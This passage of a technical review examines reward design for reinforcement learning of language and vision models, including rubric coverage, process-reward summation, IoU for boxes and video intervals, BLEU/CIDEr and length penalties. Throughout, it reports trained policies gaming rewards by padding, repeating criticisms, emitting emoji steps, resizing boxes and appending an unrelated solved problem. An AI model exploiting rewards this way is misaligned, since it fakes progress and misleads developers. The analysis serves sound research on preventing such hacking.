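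| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to original | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Preference over original | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

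On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, GPT-5.4 preferred FORK's responses to the original model's 74.1% of the time. According to the paper's abstract, FORK improved on the original coverage reward from 10.6% to 68.0% on the medical test set and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. In the detailed results, however, 10.6% and 22.1% are the scores for OnlineRubrics. The original coverage reward scored only 3.1% and 7.1%, so FORK improved on it by more than the abstract indicates.

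The two general criteria barely helped. This is expected, since the grader applies each one once to the whole response. A policy that pads its answer can therefore lose at most those two items, while the padding may win it several others. FORK instead lowers the reward for every unnecessary sentence.

The preference reward did almost as well as FORK on overall preference, and was slightly ahead on HealthBench (89.4% to 88.6%) when Ryu and colleagues used a different prompt for the judge. FORK's clearer advantage is that its responses cover more of the rubric, though its recall on the medical test set was still 3.2 points lower than with the coverage reward. On science questions from another benchmark, FORK with β = 1.25 had a recall of 58.9%, compared with 64.4% for coverage alone.

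How the reward combines precision and recall also matters. When Ryu and colleagues took the plain average of the two, recall fell to 26.2% while precision rose to 55.3%. A single safe sentence might have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, which averages to 0.55 but gives an F1 of 0.18. Setting β to 1.25 gave a recall of 35.8%, almost the same as the coverage reward's, and a precision of 49.0%, nearly twice as high. Raising β to 2 lowered precision further without improving recall.

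### How much the graders matter

FORK relies on a language model to judge what is necessary and what is true. Ryu and colleagues chose its training grader by comparing five candidates with the majority verdict of three stronger models on 40 responses. Their choice, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had an average correlation of 0.714 with the stronger models, but only 0.534 when judging directly whether a sentence was necessary.

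They designed the credit system to avoid relying on that judgement. To test it, they took 40 responses containing 723 sentences and removed those that the system marked as unnecessary. Recall hardly changed until they had removed 40% of all the sentences. It began to fall earlier when they instead removed the sentences that the grader, asked directly, labelled unnecessary. A policy trained with these direct judgements won 44.0% of comparisons with the original model, compared with 68.0% for the policy trained with the credit system.

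The removal test used responses from the original model, though, and training may produce sentences that mislead the grader in new ways. Using a different judge, GPT-5.4, for the final evaluation offers some protection, but the grader and the judge are both language models and may share weaknesses, such as accepting false medical claims that sound authoritative. Ratings by doctors would better test whether the extra precision is real.

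Because each sentence counts as one unit, a policy could also attach an unnecessary remark to a necessary sentence, and the sentence would still count in full. An experiment with larger units suggests that this matters. When Ryu and colleagues, using the direct judgements of necessity, split responses at line breaks instead of into sentences, the average length rose from 4,312 to 5,775 and the win rate fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. Both versions still did far better than rewarding coverage alone.

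### Critiques and the counting of repeats

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to critique two responses and pick the better one. Since there are only two possible verdicts, a model can often guess correctly. Among strong models, 20 to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for critiques that resemble those of human reviewers. A grader extracts the main points from the model's critique and the human's and measures how much they overlap.

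They first measured the overlap by recall, the share of the human's points that the model had made. In a preliminary check on 49 examples, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, recall over all the points was the most accurate of the measures they compared, correctly identifying whether a critique was sound in 46 cases. It failed as a training reward because the model learned to write too many criticisms. The reward rose while benchmark performance fell. The preliminary check did not reveal this problem because its critiques came from models that had not yet learned to exploit the measure.

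Wang and colleagues then used F1. A critique earned the extra reward if its F1 exceeded 0.5 and the verdict was right. This worked for a while, but in longer runs the model began repeating its criticisms. Responses became very long and the critique reward rose unreasonably, while the reward for correct verdicts fell.

They do not explain why repetition raised the reward, but a grader that counts each copy as a separate match would be enough. Suppose the human reviewer identifies flaws A and B, and the model names A and a nonexistent flaw, X. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5, just too low for the extra reward. The model then states A three more times. The new score depends on how the grader treats the copies:

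| How the grader counts repeats | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges the copies before counting | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Counts every copy as a match | 4/5 | 1/2 | 0.62 |
| Allows one match but counts every copy as an item | 1/5 | 1/2 | 0.29 |

Merging does not penalise repetition, as with the emotion words. Counting every copy as a match rewards it, because the copies of A make the false criticism a smaller share of the total and lift the score over the threshold. Only the last method discourages repetition. Dariani and colleagues' F1 over tools and arguments treats repeated calls this way, as one-to-one matching does duplicate boxes.

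Wang and colleagues instead changed the grader's instructions, telling it to check first whether the model had made the same argument several times. The check still depends on the grader recognising the repetition, which is harder when the model rewords its criticism. Even so, the critique reward raised the 7B model's average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4% across seven tests of judging responses.

### Reasoning steps that add to the total

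An older version of the same problem affects rewards for individual reasoning steps. A process reward model is a neural network that estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. If the reward is the sum of these scores, every step judged correct raises it, including steps that contribute nothing.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5B model on maths problems with a reward of 5 points for a correct final answer and up to 1 point for each step. Six trivial steps scoring 0.9 each were therefore worth more than a correct answer. The policy learned to write many short steps, which eventually shrank to single words and even emoji. One such solution scored 146.42 points. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy from 24.90% to 30.58%. With the step scores added, accuracy instead fell to 11.16% after one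 pass through the training data.

Deducting a fixed amount per step does not reliably solve this. If the deduction is 0.5, a pointless step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.4 to the reward. Gao and colleagues constructed solutions with repeated or meaningless steps, and a reward with such a deduction could still rank these solutions above the correct one.

They proposed two other remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so steps can lose points but not earn them. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's, leaving out the final step's score. If a four-step solution has scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 before the final step, the steps earn 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. The total is 0.9, the score of the first step, and adding more steps cannot increase it. With both remedies, accuracy reached 31.44%, less than a percentage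 point above the result of rewarding correct answers alone, so the remedies mostly prevented damage.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum of step scores with the lowest step score. When they used the sum, training collapsed almost immediately, and the model learned to write preparatory thoughts without solving the problem. An extra good step does not raise the minimum, and training with this reward matched the results of training on checked answers in about 30% of the training steps.

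But the minimum can encourage solutions that are too short. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gets 0.7, while a single step scoring 0.9 gets 0.9. Cheng and colleagues saw the policy collapse to answers with one step or none. They changed the advantage calculation to prevent the one-step case, and got their best model by also checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems.

In one set of experiments, *ScalePRM* (2025) found that averaging step scores with the outcome reward led to more and more steps, while another design with no penalty on steps led to one-step solutions. When the reward had no format check, a policy that had failed to solve the given problem appended a different problem with a correct solution, and the reward model gave the whole response full marks.

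Any reward that depends on the number of steps needs a rule for where each step ends. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) identifies steps by labels that the policy writes, such as "Step 1", and acknowledges that the policy can earn more by splitting one step into many. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by dividing the reasoning into blocks of roughly equal token length. After each block, it measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A block earns credit only if it raises that probability above its previous high, so a block that repeats earlier reasoning usually earns nothing.

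## Overlap terms: the size of boxes and intervals, and shared words

A policy can resize a box as easily as it can add one, since each edge is a number in its response. Whether resizing raises the reward depends on how the designers measure overlap. The policy gets a hit reward when the centre of the predicted box falls inside the true box. A coverage reward is the share of the object that the box contains, which is recall measured in pixels. IoU also falls as the box includes more area outside the object.

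### What resizing does to IoU

Cho, Jhoo and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Scalar IoU*, write IoU for time intervals in a form that works equally well for boxes. Let *L* be the size of the target, *I* the part of the target that the prediction covers, and *F* the part of the prediction that lies outside the target. Then

IoU = *I* / (*L* + *F*)

When a prediction grows, the part added over the target raises *I* and the rest raises *F*. If a box covers the whole image, *I* equals *L* and the denominator is the area of the image, so the IoU is the object's share of the image.

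In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, an icon of 50 by 40 pixels near one corner takes up 0.2% of the area, and an object of 800 by 750 pixels takes up 60%.

| Target | Predicted box | Centre hit | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Right size, 10 pixels too far right | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Small | One pixel at the icon's centre | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Small | Whole image | 0 | 1 | 0.002 |
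| Large | Right size, 100 pixels too far right | 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Large | Left half of the object | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Large | Whole image | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

Under the coverage reward, a box around the whole image always gets the maximum score. The hit reward depends only on where the box's centre is, so the box can be any size. Under IoU, the whole-image box scores higher than a miss but lower than a good guess. For the large object, it also scores higher than a box around half the object.

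Extending a box by a thin strip raises its IoU if the share of the strip that lies on the target is greater than IoU/(1 + IoU). That share must be more than one third at an IoU of 0.5 and more than about 47% at 0.9. At an IoU of zero, any overlap with the target helps. The threshold is half the pixel-level F1 score, so it matches the break-even point for adding an item under F1.

If the centre of a prediction is right, the true size gives the highest IoU. A box with twice or half the correct width and height has an IoU of 1/4. If the centre is wrong, a larger prediction can score higher. Suppose an event lasts from second 20 to second 30 and the policy predicts 25 to 35, for an IoU of 1/3. Doubling the interval around the same centre gives 20 to 40 and an IoU of 1/2. Any further growth lowers the score.

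Under IoU, a model that is unsure of a location may gain nothing by enlarging its box. Suppose a button 100 pixels wide is equally likely to be in either of two positions, 50 pixels apart. A box around one position has an IoU of 1 or 1/3, which averages 0.67. A box around both is 150 pixels wide and scores 0.67 wherever the button is. If one position is more likely, a box around that position has the higher average. If the positions also differ vertically, the joint box includes empty corners and scores lower. Under the coverage reward, the joint box scores 1, while a box around one position averages 0.75.

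### Box size in *GUI-G1*

In *GUI-G1*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) measured how box size changed during training. Their model takes a screenshot of a graphical user interface (GUI) and an instruction, and draws a box around the matching button, icon or text. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on 900 examples from mobile, desktop and web screens, with eight rollouts per example and no KL penalty.

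With a hit reward, accuracy rose and the boxes shrank until they were smaller than the targets, and IoU fell later in training. With an IoU reward, IoU rose, the boxes grew and accuracy fell. The paper plots the box sizes as curves without numbers, and the comparison uses one small model, so the direction of the changes is clearer than their extent.

The IoU reward and the hit reward can favour different boxes. For example, a button spans pixels 200 to 300 horizontally, and two boxes both have the right height. One runs from 220 to 250, so its IoU is 0.30 and its centre is on the button. The other runs from 200 to 450, so its IoU is 0.40 but its centre, at 325, is outside the button. The IoU reward favours the large box, while the hit reward favours the small one. Zhou and colleagues give a similar explanation: among the sampled boxes, small ones tend to capture the core of the target, while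 large ones tend to overlap it more.

Shrinking the box is a problem only if the designers need the target's outline. It earns no extra hit reward if the centre stays fixed, and a small box does no harm if the software only clicks the centre. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that predicts a point instead of a box and is rewarded when the point lands inside the target. More detailed rewards performed about as well. *GUI-C²* (2026) keeps both outputs, with a click reward for the point and an IoU reward for an auxiliary box that helps the system refine its prediction.

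Zhou and colleagues did want accurate boxes. Adding the hit and IoU rewards together was not enough, because one could still dominate training. They therefore added a term based on the four edges of the box. For each edge, let *a* be 1 minus its error as a fraction of the image's width or height. The term is the harmonic mean of the four values:

*R*<sub>Box</sub> = 4 / (1/*a*₁ + 1/*a*₂ + 1/*a*₃ + 1/*a*₄)

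The total reward is the hit reward plus 0.25 times the IoU plus 0.125 times *R*<sub>Box</sub>. With all three terms, accuracy and IoU improved, and the boxes came closer to the true sizes.

Training with *R*<sub>Box</sub> alone failed, and the model did not even learn the output format. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the term rewards bad predictions too highly, and the formula supports this explanation. For the 50-by-40 icon, a box of the right size placed 200 pixels to one side does not overlap the icon at all but still scores 0.89.

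The term also does little to stop boxes from shrinking around small targets. If the icon is in the middle of the image, a one-pixel box at its centre scores 0.98, while a box around the whole image scores 0.52. For small targets, *R*<sub>Box</sub> mainly discourages oversized boxes, leaving the IoU term to discourage tiny ones. The final model reached 90.3% accuracy on ScreenSpot, a benchmark for this task, but Zhou and colleagues had also removed the reasoning step and changed the GRPO objective, so this figure does not isolate the term's contribution.

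### Do models inflate boxes to maximise IoU?

In *GUI-G1*, boxes grew under an IoU reward. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of reward hacking, cite the paper for the claim that models can inflate boxes to maximise IoU. Inflation cannot maximise IoU, because only the exact box scores 1. At most, a larger box makes up for part of an error in position.

The survey also cites *GUI-G1* for boxes that shrink to one pixel or expand to the whole image to raise hit rates, but *GUI-G1* reports neither extreme. A one-pixel box would keep the hit reward if its centre fell on the target, while a whole-image box would earn it only when the target covered the middle of the screen. Expanding to the whole image would reliably exploit a reward that only checked whether the box contained the target.

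GRPO may also favour large boxes for another reason when the policy cannot find the target. Suppose the target is equally likely to be in any cell of a 4-by-4 grid. A guess at one cell is right one time in 16, and a box around the whole grid always has an IoU of 1/16, so both have an average IoU of 0.0625. Now suppose that, in a group of eight rollouts, seven guess single cells at random and one boxes the whole grid. In 64% of such groups, all seven guesses miss, so the large box has the only score above zero and gets an advantage of +2.65. When exactly one guess is right, the large box gets an advantage of −0.21. Training therefore favours the large box, even though its average IoU is no higher. This could explain some of the growth that Zhou and colleagues saw, but they did not test it.

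### Intervals in video

The same formula applies when the policy must find an event in a video, and plain IoU can work well there. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward of IoU plus format. Averaged over two benchmarks, 61.9% of the trained model's predictions had an IoU above 0.5 and 37.2% had one above 0.7, compared with about 30% and 16% for the original model. A prediction more than 1.43 times as long as the event cannot have an IoU above 0.7, so the policy had not just learned to predict very long intervals.

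The proposed reward, SUTURE, addresses a different weakness of IoU, which can give two predictions the same score for finding different parts of an event. SUTURE gives more weight to the parts that fewer rollouts in the group cover, especially when the rollouts disagree. Suppose six of eight rollouts cover only the first half of an event and two cover only the second half. Plain IoU gives them all 0.5, while SUTURE gives the six 0.39 and the two 0.61. Average IoU on the two benchmarks rose from 54.8% to 59.2%. SUTURE still discourages overlong intervals because it does not change the denominator, and any interval that covers the whole event scores the same as before.

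*VideoTemp-o3* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had worse results with plain IoU. Its model can cut out a section of a long video and look at it more closely before answering. They report that an IoU reward led the model to choose arbitrary intervals, so they subtracted 0.1 from the reward whenever the IoU was below 0.1. The results below are for ReXTime, which tests both answers and intervals, and VideoMMMU, which tests answers.

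| Interval reward | Average IoU, ReXTime | Accuracy, ReXTime | Accuracy, VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 73.7 | 51.6 |
| Plain IoU | 23.8 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
| IoU with the penalty | 29.5 | 74.4 | 53.2 |

Rewarding IoU without the penalty gave a lower average IoU than not rewarding it at all. The model takes several turns per video, which may explain why the result differs from Cho and colleagues', but Liu and colleagues do not report whether the arbitrary intervals were too long, too short or in the wrong place.

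The penalty can also encourage overlong intervals. Suppose an event takes up 12% of a video, so predicting the whole video earns 0.12. A more specific guess has a 15% chance of finding the event with an IoU of 0.9 and otherwise misses. Under plain IoU, the specific guess averages 0.135, slightly more than the whole-video prediction. With the penalty, its average falls to 0.05, while the whole-video prediction still earns 0.12 because its IoU is above the threshold.

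### Thresholds, boundary terms and products

*RAVEN* (2025), which finds violations in advertising videos, gives a reward of 1 if the IoU is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, to allow for imprecise annotations. But a prediction that contains a 10-second event can last almost 20 seconds and still earn the full reward. The threshold also changes the result in the earlier example of the button with two possible positions. The box around both has an IoU of 0.67 either way, so it always earns 1, whereas a box around one position earns 1 only half the time. With a threshold of 0.7, the joint box would earn nothing.

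A prediction that contains the target can be almost 1/τ times the target's size without falling below an overlap threshold of τ. *Vision-R1* (Zhan et al.) raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, which reduces that limit from 2 to 1.33 times the target's size. *RAVEN* instead adds a smaller term that rises as the predicted start and end approach the true ones, so a tighter interval still earns a higher reward.

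*Time-R1* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes boundary errors in the main score by multiplying IoU by two factors, one for the start time and one for the end time. Each factor is 1 minus the error as a fraction of the video's length. If the event fills a 30-second video and the model predicts seconds 10 to 25, the IoU is 0.5 and the factors are 0.67 and 0.83, so the reward is 0.28.

These factors strongly discourage predicting the whole video when the event is short. For an event from second 45 to second 55 of a 100-second video, predicting the whole video gives an IoU of 0.1 but a reward of only 0.03. The factors reduce the reward less when the error is small. Predicting 50 to 60 earns 0.30 instead of 0.33, and in an hour-long video the factors would barely reduce the reward for the same five-second shift. A prediction that doesn't overlap the event still earns zero, however close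 it is.

Adding the boundary factors did not help on its own. The share of predictions with an IoU above 0.7 was 13.2% with plain IoU and 12.9% with the factors. When the model trained for several passes through the data, the factors raised the share from 14.2% to 16.4%. The benchmark has 800 items, so even a two-point difference could be chance.

*TAR* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses a "soft IoU" so that near misses score better than distant ones. If the predicted and true intervals overlap, soft IoU is the same as IoU. If they don't overlap, it is minus the gap between them, divided by the time from the earliest start to the latest end. For example, if the event runs from 3.4 to 12.2 seconds and the model predicts 15.4 to 18.0, the gap is 3.2 seconds and the span is 14.6, so the score is −0.22.

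Lengthening an interval that misses the event can therefore raise its score, even if it extends away from the event. Moving the end from 18 to 60 seconds leaves the gap at 3.2 but stretches the span to 56.6, which raises the score to −0.06. A long miss still scores below any interval that overlaps the event, so the flaw matters mainly when few rollouts in a group overlap it. The model reached an average IoU of 61.1% on Charades-STA, a standard benchmark, so the flaw did not prevent good results. Dividing the gap by the length of the video instead of the span would remove the incentive to stretch.

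Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *DELTAVID*, trained a model to spot differences between two nearly identical videos. When the model must give both a region and a time span for a difference, the reward multiplies spatial IoU by temporal IoU, so the right region at the wrong time earns little. Multiplying also discourages oversized predictions more strongly than averaging would. If a change occupies a quarter of the frame for a fifth of the video, predicting the whole frame for the whole video earns 0.05, but would earn 0.225 if the two scores were averaged.

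When two scores are multiplied, a gain in the lower one raises the reward more than an equal gain in the higher one. The original model's temporal score was 40.57 and its spatial score was 69.78, so 0.1 more temporal IoU would add about 0.07 to the reward, and 0.1 more spatial IoU about 0.04. After training, the temporal score had risen to 64.00 and the spatial score was nearly unchanged at 69.33, which fits this pattern. But many training examples required only a region or only a time span, and Yang and colleagues did not compare the product with a sum.

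### Shared words

Precision and recall can also measure how many words an output shares with a reference text. Precision-like scores favour short outputs, because a model can raise precision by leaving out doubtful words, while recall-like scores favour long ones, because adding words can raise recall. IoU penalises intervals that are either too short or too long. An interval that covers half of an event and nothing else scores 0.5, as does one that contains the whole event but is twice as long.

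Researchers in machine translation guarded against this long before anyone trained language models with GRPO. In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced BLEU, which compares a translation with human references. It is based on precision, measured for single words and for sequences of two, three and four words. Plain precision can be inflated by repeating a word. If the reference is "the cat is on the mat", an output consisting of "the" seven times has a precision of 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, giving credit for a word only as many times as it appears in a reference, which reduces the score to 2/7.

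Clipping does not stop very short outputs. Every word and word pair in "the cat" matches the reference, so both precisions are 1. BLEU handles this with a brevity penalty. If the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, the score is multiplied by

1 if *c* > *r*, and *e*<sup>1 − *r*/*c*</sup> otherwise

For "the cat", the factor is *e*<sup>−2</sup>, or 0.14. BLEU needs no such factor for long outputs because extra words already lower precision. By contrast, the count penalty for object detection applies only when the list is too long.

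The brevity penalty can also let filler raise the score. Suppose a simplified BLEU uses only words and word pairs, and the policy adds four unrelated words to "the cat". The brevity penalty disappears, while the precisions fall to 2/6 and 1/5. Their geometric mean is 0.26, so the padded output scores higher than the two correct words alone.

BLEU was designed to score a whole test set. It adds up the lengths of all sentences, so a longer translation can offset a short one elsewhere. A training reward that scores each rollout separately does not allow this offsetting.

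CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh introduced in 2015 for image captions, scores a caption by comparing it with several written by people. It gives more weight to words and phrases that are rare across the image set, because these are more informative about a particular picture. A caption could raise its score by repeating such words in a long sentence, so the researchers proposed CIDEr-D, a version that is harder to game. It multiplies the similarity to each reference by exp(−*d*²/72), where *d* is the difference in length in words. The factor is 0.61 for a difference of six words and 0.14 for 12, whether the caption is longer or shorter than the reference.

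With only the length factor, a caption could still repeat high-scoring words until it reached the right length, so CIDEr-D also clips the counts of repeated phrases.

Even with both protections, models trained with reinforcement learning could still exploit CIDEr-D. In 2017, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues trained captioning models directly on this score and found that much of the gain came from sentence fragments such as "with a". These phrases are common in human captions, and the score did not require complete sentences. The researchers solved the problem by counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word, which made unfinished captions score much lower.

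## Penalties on response length and how they fail

CIDEr-D can penalise a caption for being too long because it compares the caption with human-written ones of a suitable length. A chat reply or a maths solution usually has no such reference. Designers therefore have to decide how much to penalise length, and most subtract a set amount from the reward for each token.

Developers penalise response length partly because learned reward models tend to favour long replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer. If the reward model favours length, the model being trained can get a higher reward by writing longer responses. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Singhal and colleagues, investigated the correlation between length and reward in RLHF. *ODIN* (2024), by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, was an early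 attempt to train a reward model whose scores do not depend on length.

Newer reward models still have the problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* used one from 2025 to train Qwen3-4B as a chat assistant. The model's average reply on one benchmark grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens, and its score from an AI judge rose from 66.6 to 85.8. On another benchmark, which corrects for the judge's preference for long replies, its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. The larger Qwen3-8B's replies also doubled in length, but its corrected score rose from 50.2 to 53.5, so some of its improvement was probably real.

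Reasoning models can become wordy for a different reason. A program that checks only the final answer neither rewards nor penalises length, so the policy can keep any habit that occasionally corrects an answer, such as rechecking the result. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, GRPO training lengthened a 7B model's solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%.

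Training does not always lengthen reasoning, though. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025) trained a model to decide whether a story contains a plot hole, and rewarded it only for correct answers. Accuracy rose from 57% to 89%, while the average response shrank from 400 to 115 tokens. It is therefore worth training without a length penalty first, to see whether one is needed.

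### The main designs

Let *R* be the task reward and ℓ the length of a response in tokens. Most designs add a length term *S* with weight λ, giving a total reward of *R* + λ*S*. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* gives the formulas for several of these designs and proposes one that multiplies *R* by *S* instead.

| Design | Length term *S* | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Linear deduction | −ℓ | *R* + λ*S* |
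| Soft limit (DAPO) | 0 until the response comes within *B* tokens of a limit *T*, then falling steadily to −1 at *T* | *R* + λ*S* |
| Target budget (L1) | Minus the distance between ℓ and a target *T* | *R* + λ*S* |
| Comparison within the group (Kimi k1.5) | 0.5 − (ℓ − shortest) / (longest − shortest), but never above 0 for a wrong answer | *R* + λ*S* |
| Multiplicative rescaling | 1 / (1 + αℓ / average length in the group) | *R* × *S* |

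The linear penalty subtracts the same amount for every token. DAPO's soft limit has the same shape as the length term that Li and colleagues used for questions about video. It discourages the policy from running out of space, but it doesn't prevent padding in shorter responses. With a limit of 16,000 tokens and a buffer of 4,000, a response of 11,000 tokens receives no penalty even if half of it is repetition.

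L1 (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) suits cases where a particular length is wanted. It penalises responses that are shorter or longer than the target, so a policy that finishes early can gain by padding. If the target is 1,000 tokens and the penalty per token of deviation, λ, is 0.0005, a solution that ends after 600 tokens loses 0.2, and 400 tokens of filler would recover it. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a shopping system described below, warns that a policy can fill such a budget with repetition.

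Kimi k1.5 sets its length term by comparing the lengths of responses to the same prompt. Suppose a group contains right answers of 400 and 1,000 tokens and wrong answers of 700 and 1,600. The right answers get length terms of 0.5 and 0, and the wrong ones get 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer gains nothing for being short, but it loses reward if it is longer than the midpoint between the shortest and longest responses in the group. If every answer in a group is wrong, training therefore favours the shorter ones. The midpoint then falls, and the same thing can happen again. When *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* tested this design, training collapsed, which the paper attributes to the length term still applying to wrong answers.

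Multiplicative rescaling avoids this because a wrong answer's score of 0 stays 0 when multiplied, whatever the answer's length. With α at 0.33, a right answer scores 0.75 at the group's average length, 0.86 at half that length and 0.60 at twice it. On AIME 2024, a 7B model trained this way scored 60.1% and used 7,923 tokens per problem, while one trained with ordinary GRPO scored 57.1% and used 11,079. On a coding benchmark, it scored slightly lower than GRPO, 41.6 against 42.4, but used about 30% fewer tokens.

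In both designs that compare lengths within a group, the penalty for each extra token depends on how long the policy's responses currently are. If every response becomes half as long, the ratios stay the same and so does the average length term. A rollout still gains by being shorter than the others, so the pressure to shorten continues, but a chart of the average length term would not show how far the responses had shrunk. Designers therefore need to track response length separately.

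### When tokens cost more than they add

Under the linear deduction, it is possible to work out where the shortening should stop. Let *p*(*L*) be the policy's accuracy when it writes *L* tokens on average, and let *c* be the price per token. The average reward is

*p*(*L*) − *cL*

With a penalty of *c* per token, removing a token raises the reward by *c* minus whatever that token added to accuracy. Training therefore favours shorter responses as long as the last token adds less than *c*, and should stop shortening them when it adds exactly *c*. This can remove useful tokens as well as useless ones. If each of the last 500 tokens raises accuracy by a little less than *c*, the policy gets a higher reward by dropping all of them.

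In this simple model, only length changes. A policy may also learn to express the same reasoning in fewer words, which raises *p*(*L*) at every length. Whether it learns this before it starts dropping useful steps depends on what it happens to sample during training.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of the failure in *Selective Latent Thinking*. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-1B, a small model already fine-tuned on worked maths solutions. A right answer earned 1 point, and each token subtracted 0.005. A token therefore had to raise accuracy by half a percentage point to offset its penalty, and the penalty for 200 tokens cancelled the reward for a right answer.

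The table shows accuracy and length on four sets of maths word problems before training, after 30 steps and after 50. The average reward is the accuracy minus 0.005 times the length. For GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, the starting reward is 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147.

| Test | Accuracy | Tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% → 41.6% → 35.6% | 78.4 → 48.2 → 29.4 | 0.15 → 0.18 → 0.21 |
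| GSM-Hard | 15.3% → 12.2% → 8.1% | 97.3 → 59.7 → 39.5 | −0.33 → −0.18 → −0.12 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% → 60.7% → 54.3% | 40.1 → 25.7 → 16.6 | 0.44 → 0.48 → 0.46 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% → 92.2% → 83.9% | 41.3 → 27.7 → 17.7 | 0.77 → 0.78 → 0.75 |

On GSM8K, the model lost a third of its right answers, yet its average reward rose by about 0.06. Its responses became 49 tokens shorter on average, which added 0.245 to the reward, while the drop in accuracy subtracted 0.183. The lost accuracy came to about 0.0037 per token cut, less than the penalty of 0.005 per token. With a penalty of 0.003, the original model would have earned a higher reward than either of the later versions.

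After 50 steps, the model also had little reward to lose by abandoning its reasoning altogether. Xie and colleagues trained another version to answer without any reasoning, and it got 21.2% of GSM8K right. If its answers took only a few tokens each, its average reward would be about 0.2, almost the same as that of the model after 50 steps.

MultiArith and SVAMP, the two easier tests, behave differently. Between steps 30 and 50, each token cut on MultiArith lowered accuracy by about 0.008, which was more than the per-token length penalty, so the average reward fell. Because a single policy answers all these problems, shortening responses can still raise the reward on one kind of problem while lowering it on another.

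The experiment does not show that every penalty on written reasoning must fail. It penalised tokens in wrong answers as well as right ones. Xie and colleagues' own method penalises tokens only when the answer is right, and it also lets the model replace some of its text with internal vectors. That method kept 46.5% accuracy on GSM8K with 32 written tokens, although its penalty per token was twice as high.

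Multiplicative rescaling would not have rewarded this trade of accuracy for brevity either. Near the group's average length, making a response 1% longer lowers its factor by α/(1 + α) per cent, or about 0.25% when α is 0.33. The extra length therefore increases the expected reward if it raises accuracy by more than 0.25% of its current value. In the first 30 steps on GSM8K, the Llama model's responses became 39% shorter and its accuracy fell by 23%. In a group averaging 78 tokens, responses with the original length and accuracy would have received an average reward of 0.41, and the shorter, less accurate ones 0.35.

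The strength of the penalty still matters. With α at 1, the break-even figure rises to 0.5%, and *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* found that responses became much shorter but accuracy improved less. The paper suggests running a short trial to find the largest α at which a response with the highest task reward and the group's average length almost never gets a negative advantage. It used 0.33 for maths and code but only 0.00133 for chat, so a value that works for one kind of reward may be far too strong for another.

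### Hedged queries and hidden length

A length problem can also begin in the main reward. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries on a short-video platform. If someone watches a video about a phone and then searches for "price", the model adds the missing context. The platform's existing relevance model scores how well the rewrite matches videos that users clicked, videos they ignored and videos chosen at random. The reward rises when the rewrite matches the clicked videos better than the others.

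As this reward improved, the rewrites grew longer and more of them hit the 30-token limit. Wen and colleagues found that the model was hedging by adding phrases for several things the user might have meant. The relevance model gives slightly higher scores for shared words, and clicked videos cover more of these meanings than ignored ones. The extra phrases therefore raised the score for clicked videos but barely changed the score for ignored ones.

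The 30-token limit hid part of the problem. The relevance model scored only the first 30 tokens of a rewrite, because the search engine uses only those. A rewrite that would have continued for another 30 tokens got the same reward as one that ended at the limit, so the policy was not penalised for failing to stop.

Wen and colleagues multiplied the reward by two factors, one for each problem:

min(25/*L*, 1)<sup>0.05</sup> × 0.98<sup>*cut*</sup>

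Here *L* is the length in tokens, and *cut* is 1 if the limit stopped the rewrite and 0 otherwise. The factors are very mild, so a 30-token rewrite that hits the limit loses less than 3% of its reward. This could be enough because training samples 30 rewrites and teaches the model to prefer the two best over the two worst, instead of using GRPO. A small deduction can therefore matter if it changes which rewrites are picked.

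They trained the model twice on the same week of data, with and without the factors, and tested both versions on the following week:

| Measure | Without the factors | With the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of rewrites stopped by the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Full reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

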